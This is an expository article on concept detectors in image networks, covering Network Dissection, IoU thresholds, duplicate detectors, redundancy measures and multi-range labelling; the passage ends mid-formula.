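# Concept detectors in neural networks: why they duplicate one another, and whether their number can grow without more labelled data

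## What a concept detector is and how detectors are counted

A concept detector is a part of a trained neural network that becomes strongly active when the input contains something people have a word for, such as a dog, a window, stripes or the colour red. Detectors appear without anyone designing them. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found an airplane detector in a network whose training labels named only types of scene, such as airfields and hangars. Researchers look for detectors because a network is otherwise a very large set of numbers with no explanation of what they represent, and they count detectors to compare networks. Counting is complicated because many detectors in a layer end up with the same label, and because the number of different labels depends on how many concepts people have annotated.

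### Units, directions and concepts

A neural network processes its input in layers, each made of many units. Each unit computes a number from the outputs of the previous layer. In a convolutional network, a common type of image model, a unit is one channel. It is a small filter that passes over the image and produces a number at every position. These numbers form a grid called the unit's activation map. A high value in the upper left of the grid means that the upper left of the image contains the pattern the filter responds to. The grid is usually much coarser than the image. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, each of the 512 units has a map of 14 by 14 values for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

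A concept need not line up with a single unit, so researchers also test directions, which are weighted combinations of the units in one layer. Massidda and Bacciu, in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, write a direction as a pair d = (l, v), where l is the layer and v lists one weight per unit. The direction's activation map is the weighted sum of the units' maps. A single unit corresponds to the direction with weight 1 for that unit and 0 for all the others. "Unit" usually means a single neuron or channel, but Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use it for any function that turns an input into one number. This definition includes the features of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns without labels to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary.

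Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, counts something as a human concept if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. New concepts can therefore keep appearing; "smartphone" was not a human concept a hundred years ago. But to measure concept detectors, someone or something has to supply a concept mask L_c(x) for each image x and each concept c. The mask is the set of pixels in x that show c. A property that has no mask is left out of the results, even if everyone can name it.

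### Network Dissection step by step

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard way of matching units to concepts. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes the method at greater length and applies it to more networks. Without any further training, one feeds labelled images through a trained network and records how its units respond.

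The images come from Broden, short for Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections. It covers 1,197 concepts in six categories: 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. Those six figures add up to 1,376, presumably because some words belong to more than one category. The team merged synonyms, ignored distinctions of position such as "left" and "top", and kept only labels with at least ten sample images. A pixel can carry several labels, so one on the left front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Most labels mark individual pixels, but scenes and textures apply to whole images. Coverage is very uneven, with an average of 38 sample images per scene and 59,250 per colour.

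Next one has to decide when a unit is "on". For each unit k, the procedure collects the activations a_k at every position of every image and sets an activation threshold T_k that only the top 0.5 percent exceed:

P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005

Each unit has its own threshold, T_k, so units with generally large outputs have no advantage over units with small ones. The activation map is coarser than the concept mask, so the procedure enlarges it to the mask's resolution by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the new points with weighted averages of their neighbours. The unit's binary mask, M_k(x), contains every pixel of the enlarged map S_k(x) whose value is at least T_k.

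There are now two sets of pixels for every image, one where the unit is on and one where the concept is present. The score for the pair is their intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The vertical bars count pixels. The numerator counts the pixels that lie in both masks, and the denominator counts those that lie in at least one. Both counts are summed over the dataset before the division, so a perfect match in one photograph is not enough for a high score. The sums include only images that have at least one label of the same category as c, because not every source collection has labels for every category. If IoU(k, c) exceeds an alignment cut-off of 0.04, unit k counts as a detector of c. A unit may exceed the cut-off for several concepts, in which case Bau and colleagues keep only the label with the highest score.

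Dividing by the union lets IoU distinguish a concept from a broader one that is also present whenever the unit is on. Oikarinen and colleagues give an example with six images: dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey, flamingo. A "pets" unit is on for the first three. "Pet" and "animal" are both present every time the unit is on, so a score based only on those three images cannot separate them. IoU gives "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33. They also tested 18 scoring rules by deleting half of a concept's labels at random, or by adding as many false labels as there were true ones, and checking whether the score fell. IoU was one of only five that passed both tests.

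The IoU cut-off of 0.04 is more contentious. Freiesleben finds it surprisingly low and objects that it is unexplained. The second objection seems fair, but 0.04 is stricter than it looks. A unit is on for roughly 0.5 percent of the image area. If a concept covers 5 percent of that area, even a unit that is never on outside the concept scores at most 0.005/0.05, or 0.10. If the concept covers more than an eighth of the area, no unit can reach 0.04. In the 2020 version of the method, Bau and colleagues replaced the human masks with the output of a segmentation network, and even that network, a model built to outline things in images, averaged an IoU of only 0.234 on objects. The example units on the project page for Bau, Zhou and colleagues' *Network Dissection* score between 0.058 and 0.293. So a score of 0.04 indicates a weak but real match, far from a faithful outline. Changing the cut-off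 changes how many units pass, though Zhou and colleagues report that the ranking of networks stays stable.

### Total detectors, unique detectors and two ceilings

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the labelled images contain 10 million pixels and a unit is on for 50,000 of them. Dogs cover 80,000 pixels, of which 20,000 overlap the unit's mask. The union is 50,000 + 80,000 − 20,000 = 110,000 pixels, so the IoU for "dog" is 0.18. Grass covers 300,000 pixels, of which 18,000 overlap the mask. The union is 332,000 pixels, so the IoU for "grass" is 0.054. Both scores pass the threshold, but the unit is counted only as a dog detector because "dog" scores higher. If grass is not the best match of any other unit, the layer is counted as having no grass detector, even though this unit passed the threshold for grass.

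In another invented example, a whole layer has 256 units. After dissection, 120 of them have a label, but only 40 different labels occur. The layer therefore has 120 total detectors and 40 unique detectors, where the number of unique detectors is the number of different concepts with at least one detector. Zhou and colleagues use this number to measure a network's interpretability because, they argue, it better captures the diversity of the concepts that have emerged. They also report a "ratio of unique detectors", which is the number of unique detectors divided by the number of units in the layer, including those that match no concept, and not by the total number of detectors, as the name might suggest. A second invented layer, B, shows the difference.

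| | Layer A | Layer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Units | 256 | 256 |
| Total detectors | 120 | 60 |
| Unique detectors | 40 | 40 |
| Unique detectors ÷ units | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Unique detectors ÷ total detectors | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The two layers have the same value of Zhou and colleagues' ratio, but layer A averages three detectors per label and layer B averages one and a half. Measuring duplication therefore requires the total number of detectors as well as the unique count. Some recent work reports both. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), for example, lists how many detectors received a label from each Broden category and how many different labels they received.

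This way of counting has two ceilings built into it. Since each unit keeps one label, a layer of N units cannot have more than N unique detectors. Since every label comes from a fixed vocabulary of V concepts, it cannot have more than V either:

unique detectors ≤ min(N, V)

With Broden, V is 1,197, so a layer of 256 units can detect at most 256 different concepts, and a layer of 2,048 units at most 1,197. The vocabulary can be much smaller in specialised fields. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021) applied the procedure to networks that analyse chest X-rays, and one of its two annotated datasets has bounding boxes for only eight pathologies. If 100 units in any network pass against a list of eight, at least 92 must duplicate a label that another unit already has.

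The limit set by the number of units comes from the one-label rule. As *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) notes, detection alone allows many-to-many mappings, in which several units can detect one concept and one unit can detect several. If every unit-concept pair that passes is counted, the limit from the number of units disappears, but the limit set by the vocabulary remains. The one-label rule is based on the idea of a one-to-one match between units and concepts, which *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) treats as the ideal for sparse autoencoders. If there are fewer features than concepts, some concepts are missed or some features combine several, and if there are more, some features duplicate others or represent no concept.

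A low count can also mean that the labelled vocabulary doesn't match what the network's units detect. Zhou and colleagues point out that Broden has no label for a unit that detects "the corner of a room", and that a unit that detects the leg of a wooden stool may score too low on "chair" to count. The procedure also misses groups of units that represent a concept only jointly, and the count of unique concepts may be biased towards large networks.

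### When two detectors are duplicates

In layer A above, 80 of the 120 detectors repeat a label that another detector already has. Whether they are copies depends on which properties must match.

Label redundancy means that two detectors have the same or nearly the same label. It is the only kind of redundancy that the detector count reveals, and it depends on the vocabulary. If "pet" is removed from the list, the best label for the "pets" unit becomes "dog", with a score of 0.67. A unit that is on only for dogs also gets "dog", with a score of 1. The two units now share a label although they respond differently to cats, and restoring "pet" to the list would give them different labels. To catch near-synonyms, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) represents each neuron's concept as a vector, finds each neuron's closest neighbour by cosine similarity,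 and averages those similarities over the whole set. The paper warns that a high average need not mean the neurons are interchangeable. Zebra stripes and the stripes of a striped boarfish are similar in meaning, but a model that has to tell the two animals apart may use them very differently.

Activation redundancy depends only on the units' activations, so measuring it requires no labels. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) calls a unit redundant if a linear combination of other units in its layer reproduces its activations. The simplest case is two units that always output the same value.

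Two detectors are functionally redundant if they do the same job in the network, so that one can replace the other. Casper and colleagues show that identical activations do not guarantee this. In their construction, illustrated here with invented numbers, two units always output the same value u, and the next layer multiplies the first by 51 and the second by −49. Together they contribute 2u. Removing the first changes the contribution to −49u, and removing the second changes it to 51u. The network therefore needs both units unless its weights are changed.

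Removing a unit can be harmless even when its activations are unlike any other unit's in its layer, because the next layer may multiply them by zero. Such a unit is idle and duplicates nothing, so harmless removal is weak evidence of a copy. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) also points out that removing single units cannot distinguish a computation that exists in many copies from one that many units carry out jointly. The model in that paper contains both. In its first layer, roughly 180 units replicate each of a handful of operations, while in layers 9 and 10 an operation typically takes 15 to 40 units and no single unit reproduces it.

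Under Freiesleben's definition, a part of a model represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and if removing or altering it changes the role the concept plays in the prediction. Network Dissection tests the first condition. Two detectors that it gives the same label may still have different activations, and the shared label is even weaker evidence that they play the same role in the prediction.

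### What "without more annotated data" can mean

*From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023), a survey of these methods, describes the need for a comprehensive set of labelled concepts as a strong assumption that is generally hard to meet. Outlining objects pixel by pixel is slow and expensive, so it would be useful to increase the number of unique detectors without more of this work. But "without more annotated data" can mean at least three things, and a method can meet one of these conditions but not another.

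The loosest sense of "without more labelled data" is "no new masks", meaning that nobody outlines any more pixels but the list of concepts may grow. Massidda and Bacciu do this with WordNet, a lexical database that records, for example, that cats and dogs are animals. Joining the existing masks for "cat" and "dog" gives a mask for "animal". They went from 672 object labels to 1,177 concepts this way, which raised the vocabulary ceiling. The 2020 version of Network Dissection also avoids new masks, since its segmentation network can outline 1,825 concepts in new photographs. However, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) note in *CLIP-Dissect* that this network learned from dense human labels and recognises only the concepts in them.

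A stricter reading also rules out new concept names. The vocabulary is then fixed, and so is the limit it sets on the count. The count can rise only if units come to match listed concepts that had no detector before, for instance because someone has widened the layer or trained the network differently.

Requiring that no human labels enter the pipeline at any point is a much stricter condition. Oikarinen and Weng present CLIP-Dissect as needing no labelled data, and it does use unlabelled images and a list of 20,000 common English words. But it chooses a word for each unit using CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. CLIP was trained on a huge number of images paired with text, so the method still depends on human descriptions, and the word list is human too. Training a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations adds no labels, but it produces candidate detectors without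 names, and counting the different concepts they match again requires masks or names. Without human labels at any stage, nobody can compute the number of unique detectors in Bau and colleagues' sense.

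## What labelled images show about detectors and their duplicates

Researchers found object detectors in a scene classifier before they had an automatic way to count them. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) compared two networks with the same architecture. ImageNet-CNN was trained on 1.3 million images to recognise 1,000 kinds of object, and Places-CNN on 2.4 million images to recognise 205 kinds of scene. The team deleted objects from scene photographs one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal least lowered the score for the correct scene, until Places-CNN no longer recognised the scene. In the bedroom photographs, the bed remained in 87 percent of cases and the walls in only 28 percent. So the network relied on particular objects, although its training data had no labels for objects.

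Crowd workers looked at the 60 image regions that activated each unit most strongly. They named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit, and placed the theme on a six-step scale from simple colours to whole scenes. In each layer, about 60 percent of the units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their images. In the later layers, Places-CNN had more object detectors than the network trained on objects, and some objects had several detectors. The workers could use any words, so they could accurately name a unit that detected the corner of a room. But naming units by hand is too slow for networks with thousands of units per layer, so researchers built Network Dissection.

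### Which networks have the most detectors

The first Network Dissection study covered four architectures, and Zhou and colleagues extended it to five. By the number of unique detectors in the last convolutional layer, they rank ResNet first, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They suggest that depth increases this number. Width could also explain the ranking, since that layer has 2,048 units in ResNet and 256 in AlexNet. VGG ranks first when the number of unique detectors is divided by the number of units.

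In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) found that GoogLeNet's last layer was worse than VGG's at outlining concepts. They attribute this to GoogLeNet's coarser activation map, which has 7 by 7 values against VGG's 14 by 14. An earlier GoogLeNet layer with a 14 by 14 map did better than VGG. Differences between networks' last layers therefore partly reflect the resolution of their maps.

The training task has a clearer effect. Networks trained to recognise scenes from the Places collection developed more unique detectors than networks trained to recognise objects from ImageNet, probably because recognising the many objects in a scene helps to identify it. Networks trained without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from images, developed many texture detectors and few object detectors. A network that learned to add colour to black-and-white photographs never received colour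 as input and developed almost no colour detectors. Bau and colleagues hypothesise that units come to represent the concepts the task requires.

When AlexNet was trained several times on the same scenes from different random starting weights, the total number of detectors and the number of unique detectors were similar each time. The amount of duplication therefore seems to be a fairly stable property of an architecture and its task, rather than a result of chance in one training run.

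### How often people accept the labels

We need to know how often labels are right before asking why two units share one. Zhou and colleagues took AlexNet units that people had described and kept those whose descriptions other people confirmed. They then showed raters the image patches that most activated each unit, with either the human description or the Network Dissection label, without saying which. The raters voted on whether the phrase described most of the patches.

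| AlexNet layer | Interpretable units | Object units among them | Human description accepted | Network Dissection label accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 22 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 109 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 127 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 114 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels are best in the last layer, where object detectors make up the largest share of the units, but raters still rejected almost three in ten there. Quality also varies with the kind of concept. In conv5, raters accepted 75 percent of the object labels and 86 percent of the scene labels, compared with 81 percent of the human descriptions of scene units. They accepted only 39 percent of the texture labels, compared with 96 percent of the human descriptions. People describe one conv4 unit as a window detector, but its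 automatic label is "chequered". Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in conv1 to Broden, whose colour and texture words fit only a minority of the units there.

Some apparent duplicates are therefore labelling errors. If the list has no good word for either of two units, both can get the same inaccurate label.

### Why several detectors share a label

Freiesleben notes that up to 37 units in ResNet match the concept "airplane". Zhou and colleagues found almost no tendency for ResNet-152 to have more units for the object classes it detects best. They compared the number of units that detect each class with the average IoU of those units, and found a correlation of r = 0.08. They call this a weak positive correlation, but average IoU accounts for less than one percent of the variation in the number of detectors (r² = 0.0064).

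One explanation for duplicate detectors is that the labels are too coarse. Broden has the single word "dog", while ImageNet's 1,000 classes include more than a hundred breeds. A network that has to tell a beagle from a Rottweiler needs units for different ears, coats and muzzles, and many of these will overlap best with "dog". There is good evidence for this. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* reports over a hundred dog-related neurons in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, some of them specific to particular fur textures. A less extensively trained ResNet50 uses one unit for mop-like things to detect both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a mop-like coat, while the more extensively trained network has a separate unit for the Komondor. When Zhou and colleagues trained a scene-recognition network further on ImageNet, several units turned into dog detectors.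 They also observed that detectors of the same object within one network respond to visibly different things. If this explanation is right, many duplicates would disappear if the labels were more specific.

Two units can also share a label because one of them responds to several concepts. Fong and Vedaldi describe a unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer that responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. The one-label rule gives this unit only the label that best overlaps with its activations. If that label is "horse", the unit counts as a duplicate of any unit that specifically detects horses.

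Common concepts also have an advantage in the contest for a unit's single label, and this follows from the arithmetic of IoU. The activation threshold makes every unit "on" at about 0.5 percent of positions, however rare the thing it responds to. Take an invented set of 10 million labelled pixels, so that a unit is on for 50,000. Suppose donkeys cover 1,500 pixels and horses 40,000, and the unit's strongest responses cover every donkey pixel. It must still be on for 48,500 other pixels. If 10,000 of them lie on horses, the scores are

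IoU(donkey) = 1,500 / 50,000 = 0.03

IoU(horse) = 10,000 / (50,000 + 40,000 − 10,000) = 0.125

The donkey detector fails the cut-off for "donkey" and gets the label "horse". If a unit is on for 0.5 percent of the area, a concept that covers less than 0.02 percent of it cannot reach an IoU of 0.04. Broden admits labels with as few as ten images, among tens of thousands, so some of its concepts probably cover too little area to reach that value unless they fill most of the frame. It is less clear how many duplicates arise this way, because Zhou and colleagues correlated the number of detectors with average IoU, not with label frequency.

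### Families of transformed copies

Two units may also detect the same thing in different positions or forms. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found that many units in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, are transformed versions of one another. Its early layers have ten curve detectors, each for a different orientation. One can check that these are rotated versions of one another by rotating an image that activates one of them and watching the others respond in turn.

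The mathematical name for this is equivariance. A function f is equivariant if transforming its input has the same effect as transforming its output:

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Here x is the image around some point, f(x) lists the activations of the ten curve detectors, and g is a rotation by a tenth of a turn. Rotating the image moves each activation one place along the list. Real families of detectors satisfy this only approximately, and some are missing members.

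Rotated copies of a detector are common in early layers, while mirror-image pairs, such as detectors for dog snouts facing left and right, become frequent in the middle layers. Olah and colleagues also found versions of dog-head units for short and long snouts, and units in a scene classifier that differ in camera perspective. A network without convolution has to learn a separate detector for each position in the image, but a convolutional network largely avoids needing these copies because it applies each unit across the whole image.

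Broden's labels don't distinguish left from right, so detectors for left-facing and right-facing snouts would normally share a label even though the network uses them differently. A later unit in InceptionV1 combines left-facing and right-facing dog heads into a detector that works for either direction. Its weights from the two inputs are mirror images of each other, as one would expect if the inputs serve the same function for opposite directions. Removing the left-facing input, for example, would presumably harm the detection of left-facing dogs.

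### Concepts spread over several units

So far each detector has counted as a complete detector in its own right. Fong and Vedaldi tested that assumption by comparing the best single unit for each concept with a weighted combination of all the units in the layer. For a concept c they learned one weight w_k per unit from labelled images and predicted its mask as

M(x; w) = σ(Σ_k w_k · 1[A_k(x) > T_k])

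The bracket equals 1 where unit k is above its activation threshold and 0 elsewhere, and the function σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. A pixel belongs to the predicted mask if that value exceeds one half. Both the single unit and the combination were tested on outlining concepts in images that were not used to choose the unit or the weights.

In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the weighted combination of units equalled or beat the best single unit for 75.7 percent of the concepts, and in its first layer for 91.6 percent. Most of the failures involved very small objects or concepts with so few labelled examples that the learned weights overfitted. Performance peaked at about 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

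This gives another reason for repeated labels. If 16 units together outline dogs best, several of them may each pass the cut-off for "dog". Fong and Vedaldi's correlations are consistent with this. For 82 percent of concepts in that layer, units with a higher individual IoU tended to receive larger positive weights. But exact copies would add nothing to the combination, so the improvement must come from units that respond at least somewhat differently. Several "dog" units can therefore be parts of one better detector, and choosing one to represent them all would lose information.

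Fong and Vedaldi found that the best single unit for a concept scored an IoU of exactly 0 on many images containing that concept, often because its activation never rose above its threshold. The IoU over the whole dataset hides these misses, since a unit can pass the cut-off by outlining some dogs and missing the rest. Two "dog" units may therefore respond to largely separate sets of dogs.

### Near copies in wide layers

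Some layers nevertheless contain real redundancy. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, looked for it without using concept labels. They kept a random subset of the neurons in the last hidden layer of a wide trained network, set the others to zero, and, without retraining the network, measured how well it classified images. They repeated the test with 500 random subsets of each size.

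A small subset of a layer's neurons was enough to classify almost all the training images correctly. This took about 100 of 512 neurons on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and about 200 of 1,024 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Adding more neurons still reduced the error on new images, but only in the way that repeating a noisy measurement improves its average. The part of the error that a wider layer could remove shrank roughly as 1/√w, where w is the number of neurons kept.

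The team calls such a subset a clone. A weighted sum of its neurons reproduces the activations of the whole layer almost perfectly, and the small errors that remain are nearly uncorrelated. Most neurons in the layer are close to linear combinations of others, which Casper and colleagues call activation redundancy. By this measure, the CIFAR-10 layer contains about five clones. Clones appeared only when the team penalised large weights and trained the network until it made no errors on its training images.

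A clone is a group of perhaps a hundred neurons, so the result does not imply that every unit has its own duplicate. The tests also concern the last hidden layer, which in the CIFAR networks averages each channel over the whole image. Two units could have similar averages while responding to different parts of the image, and Network Dissection would distinguish them. Still, if almost any random hundred neurons can perform the task, the information about each useful concept cannot be confined to a few units.

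*Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) describes a related pattern, in which many random subsets of a layer perform about as well as the whole layer on various new tasks. In a ResNet50 trained to resist deliberately misleading images, a random 10 percent of the neurons scored more than 90 percent similar to the full layer on a standard measure for comparing sets of activations. The effect was much weaker in an ordinarily trained ResNet50, and it varied with the new task. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025) cites both lines of work to argue that redundancy contributes to robustness and generalisation. If so, a network with fewer copies may have more varied labels and still perform worse.

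Nobody seems to have sorted the 37 airplane units into finer detectors, transformed versions, partners and near copies. The evidence for finer detectors and transformed versions is the most direct, because it comes from looking at what individual units respond to. The evidence for near copies is quantitative and strong, but it concerns groups of neurons in special layers and under special training conditions.

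### The SemanticLens redundancy score

SemanticLens measures label redundancy without a fixed list of words. For each neuron k it takes the image regions that activate the neuron most, typically 30, and passes them to a foundation model, a large pretrained network that turns an image into a vector. The average of these vectors, ϑ_k, stands for the neuron's concept. The similarity of two neurons is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

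s(k, j) = (ϑ_k · ϑ_j) / (‖ϑ_k‖ ‖ϑ_j‖)

The redundancy of a set of m neurons is the average similarity of each neuron to its closest neighbour:

R = (1/m) Σ_k max_{j≠k} s(k, j)

R uses only the closest neighbour, so it does not measure how many copies there are. In a layer of 100 neurons, R is 1 if there are 50 concepts with two identical detectors each, and it is also 1 if all 100 neurons detect the same concept. R measures how closely the nearest concepts resemble one another, so a score of 0.84 does not mean that 84 percent of the neurons are duplicates.

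Cosine similarity agrees well with human judgement. SemanticLens asked people to pick the odd one out of three sets of images, two from one neuron and one from another, and they were right 85.6 percent of the time. Choosing by cosine similarity was right in over 97 percent of cases, but the people were crowd workers in a hurry, so their accuracy may be a low standard.

Among networks pretrained on ImageNet, the larger and wider ones, such as ResNet101, were more redundant. The narrow ResNet18 had more polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated concepts. The team suggests that a wide layer has enough units for several to detect the same concept, while a narrow layer has so few that one unit must detect several concepts. It then trained smaller sets of networks on a few ImageNet classes to test what changes redundancy. Dropout, which switches units off at random during training,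 raised redundancy from 81.6 to 85.1 percent in a VGG-13 but barely affected two ResNets. A sparsity penalty on activations lowered redundancy from 81.6 to 52.9 percent in VGG-13 and from 84.4 to 44.8 percent in ResNet34. In a VGG-13 with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, the same penalty raised redundancy from 79.1 to 82.8 percent.

Harder tasks mostly reduced redundancy, which fits the idea that spare capacity goes into copies. Longer training also reduced it, mainly in the first 100 passes through the data. This seems to conflict with the finding by Doimo and colleagues that clones need long training to form, but the two measures can give different results. SemanticLens would count units that respond to different-looking images as distinct, even though they may be predictable from combinations of other units.

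The SemanticLens paper warns that neurons with similar meanings may still have different functions, so a high score for ResNet101 does not prove that it could do without some of its units.

### Freiesleben's objections and the reply

Freiesleben doubts that the units Network Dissection matches to concepts actually represent them. He objects to the low cut-off, and also that even in ResNet, the network with the most unique detectors, only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit, while many of those match several. He also argues that the units contribute too little to the network's performance. In a follow-up study by the Network Dissection group, removing units reduced accuracy on the affected class by about 8 percent on average, and by 50 percent in one extreme case. He infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably only slightly reduce ResNet's ability to recognise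 airplanes.

The inference about the 37 units is the weakest part of the argument. If the units back one another up, removing one will do little harm because 36 remain, and removing all of them could do much more harm than the single removals suggest. He seems right to demand such tests, but duplication makes tests on individual units hard to interpret.

The figure of a quarter is harder to dismiss, but it could have several causes. Some concepts are too rare in Broden to reach the cut-off. Others may be represented only by combinations of units, which a search for single units misses but Fong and Vedaldi's method can recover. The unmatched concepts are therefore evidence against the idea that each concept has its own unit, which is mainly what Freiesleben argues against, but they are much weaker evidence that the network has not learned those concepts.

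The low cut-off matters less for comparing networks, because Bau and colleagues found that the networks' order stays stable when the cut-off changes. This supports the claim that ResNet has more unique detectors than AlexNet. Absolute figures still depend on the cut-off, and the quarter would shrink under a stricter one and grow under a looser one. The amount of duplication can also change, since the number of detectors per label can change in two networks without affecting their order.

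## How thresholds change the count and the duplicates

A stricter alignment cut-off removes units from the count but never changes a unit's label, because each unit takes its label from its best-scoring concept. The activation threshold can also change the labels, because it determines which pixels count as "on" and so which concept scores highest. Two units with different labels at one activation threshold can share a label at another, even though the network hasn't changed.

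### Why a loose threshold creates duplicates

Zhou and colleagues relabelled the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer at a range of activation thresholds. The strictest left each unit on at 0.25 percent of positions and the loosest at 4 percent, compared with the standard 0.5 percent. Thresholds stricter than the standard missed some objects, while looser ones gave more units general labels, such as colours and textures. In their examples, a unit that responds to paintings and another that responds to horses get different labels at the standard threshold, but "brown" is the best label for both at loose thresholds.

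The arithmetic of IoU explains much of this. In an invented example with 10 million labelled pixels, horses cover 40,000 and brown covers 900,000, which is about average if eleven colour names divide up all the pixels. At the standard threshold, 20,000 of the horse unit's active pixels lie on horses and 30,000 on something brown. At the loosest threshold, 30,000 lie on horses and 160,000 on something brown.

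| | On at 0.5% of pixels | On at 4% of pixels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active pixels | 50,000 | 400,000 |
| IoU for "horse" | 0.286 | 0.073 |
| IoU for "brown" | 0.033 | 0.140 |

The score for "brown" has quadrupled because the unit's mask is now closer in size to the brown area, even though the brown share of the active area has fallen from 60 to 40 percent. The painting unit would get the same label for the same reason.

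A loose activation threshold also makes the alignment cut-off of 0.04 easier to pass by accident. A unit that ignored colour would have about 9 percent of its active pixels on brown. It would need 73 percent to count as a brown detector at the standard threshold, but only 12.5 percent at the loosest.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, argue that size cannot be the whole explanation. They labelled 100 units at thresholds from the top 0.5 percent of activations to the top 50 percent, and also found that colour labels became more common and object labels less common as the threshold fell. Colours and objects have similar average areas in their data, so they conclude that area cannot explain the difference. If that average is per mask, the argument is weak, because IoU sums over the whole dataset, and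 in Broden the average colour occurs in more than a hundred times as many images as the average object. Their better argument is that equally large ranges from the bottom and top of the distribution produced different mixes of labels, so a unit's weak and strong activations seem to respond to different things.

### A label for each range of activations

La Rosa and colleagues therefore replaced the single threshold with several ranges. They collect all of a unit's non-zero activations on a labelled dataset and sort them into five clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby values. The lowest and highest values in each cluster become the ends of a range, and the unit's mask for that range contains the pixels whose activation lies between them. They then find the label with the highest IoU for each range.

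Each unit gets five labels, one per range, and a label can combine up to three concepts, as in "black or blue or grey". Network Dissection is the special case with one range, the top 0.5 percent, and one concept per label. Searching combinations used to take more than an hour per unit for a single range. Estimating the highest IoU each candidate could reach beforehand cut the average number of exact calculations from 39,656 to 129 and the time to under two minutes.

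In a ResNet18 trained to recognise scenes, the average IoU fell steadily from 0.27 in the lowest of the five activation ranges to 0.09 in the highest. The labels in the lowest range were mostly combinations of colours, sometimes with a general concept such as "sky", and the same few recurred across the units. When the team applied the method to untrained networks, all five ranges got labels of this kind. These are default labels, which the search returns when activations contain no information about concepts. Their high IoU doesn't show that the weakest activations are the best detectors, because size alone can produce it. For example, a range that covers a random third of the pixels has an IoU of 0.25 with a label that covers half of them.

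La Rosa and colleagues counted the default labels in 128 units from each of two networks. In ResNet18, 93 percent of the units had a default label in the lowest activation range and 37 percent had one in the second, but almost none had one in the upper three. DenseNet161's activations could also be negative, so values near zero fell in the middle range, where 95 percent of units had a default label. By these figures, default labels make up about a quarter of all labels in ResNet18 and almost two fifths in DenseNet161. Giving each unit five labels raises the maximum number of unique detectors from N to 5N, but many of the extra labels are duplicates that reveal nothing about what the network has learned.

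The higher activation ranges are more informative. One unit responds to streets in more and more specific settings as its activation rises. Another has the labels "windmill", "closet" and "amusement park" in different ranges, so a single threshold would miss two of its three concepts. La Rosa and colleagues judged by eye that about 85 percent of the units had unrelated labels across their ranges, while Mu and Andreas had found 31 percent looking only at the highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues warn that these judgements are subjective, and there are also more chances for a mismatch with five labels than with one.

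They also noticed that weaker activations often lie around the object that the strongest ones detect. Enlarging a coarse activation map may cause some of this. Interpolation fills in intermediate values between a strong response on a car and no response in the sky, and these values fall on whatever surrounds the car. A label for a middle range of activations may then name the background.

Splitting the activations more finely doesn't keep producing new concepts. With 10 or 15 clusters instead of five, many labels recurred across clusters, and fewer than about 30 percent were new.

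La Rosa and colleagues tested whether the network uses the weaker activations by masking one range at a time and counting how often the prediction changed. Masking the lowest range changed 9.7 percent of predictions, and masking any of the others changed between 11.6 and 13.8 percent. Masking only the top 0.5 percent of activations changed 12.9 percent. They conclude that the full spectrum of activations matters. That seems right, though the top 0.5 percent covers far fewer positions, so each of its activations must matter much more on average. The result for the lowest range also shows that activations with an uninformative label can still affect the output.

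*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) works in the opposite direction, from concepts to ranges. It takes labelled examples of a concept, computes the mean and standard deviation of a neuron's activations on them, and assigns the concept a range around that mean. A wider range includes more examples but also more activations that have little to do with the concept. Since each concept gets its own range, one neuron can detect several concepts.

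### Thresholds that adapt to the unit, the concept or the layer

A threshold can also adapt to both the unit and the concept. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, studied generators, which are networks that produce images. For each unit u and concept c they chose the activation threshold

t(u, c) = argmax_t I / H

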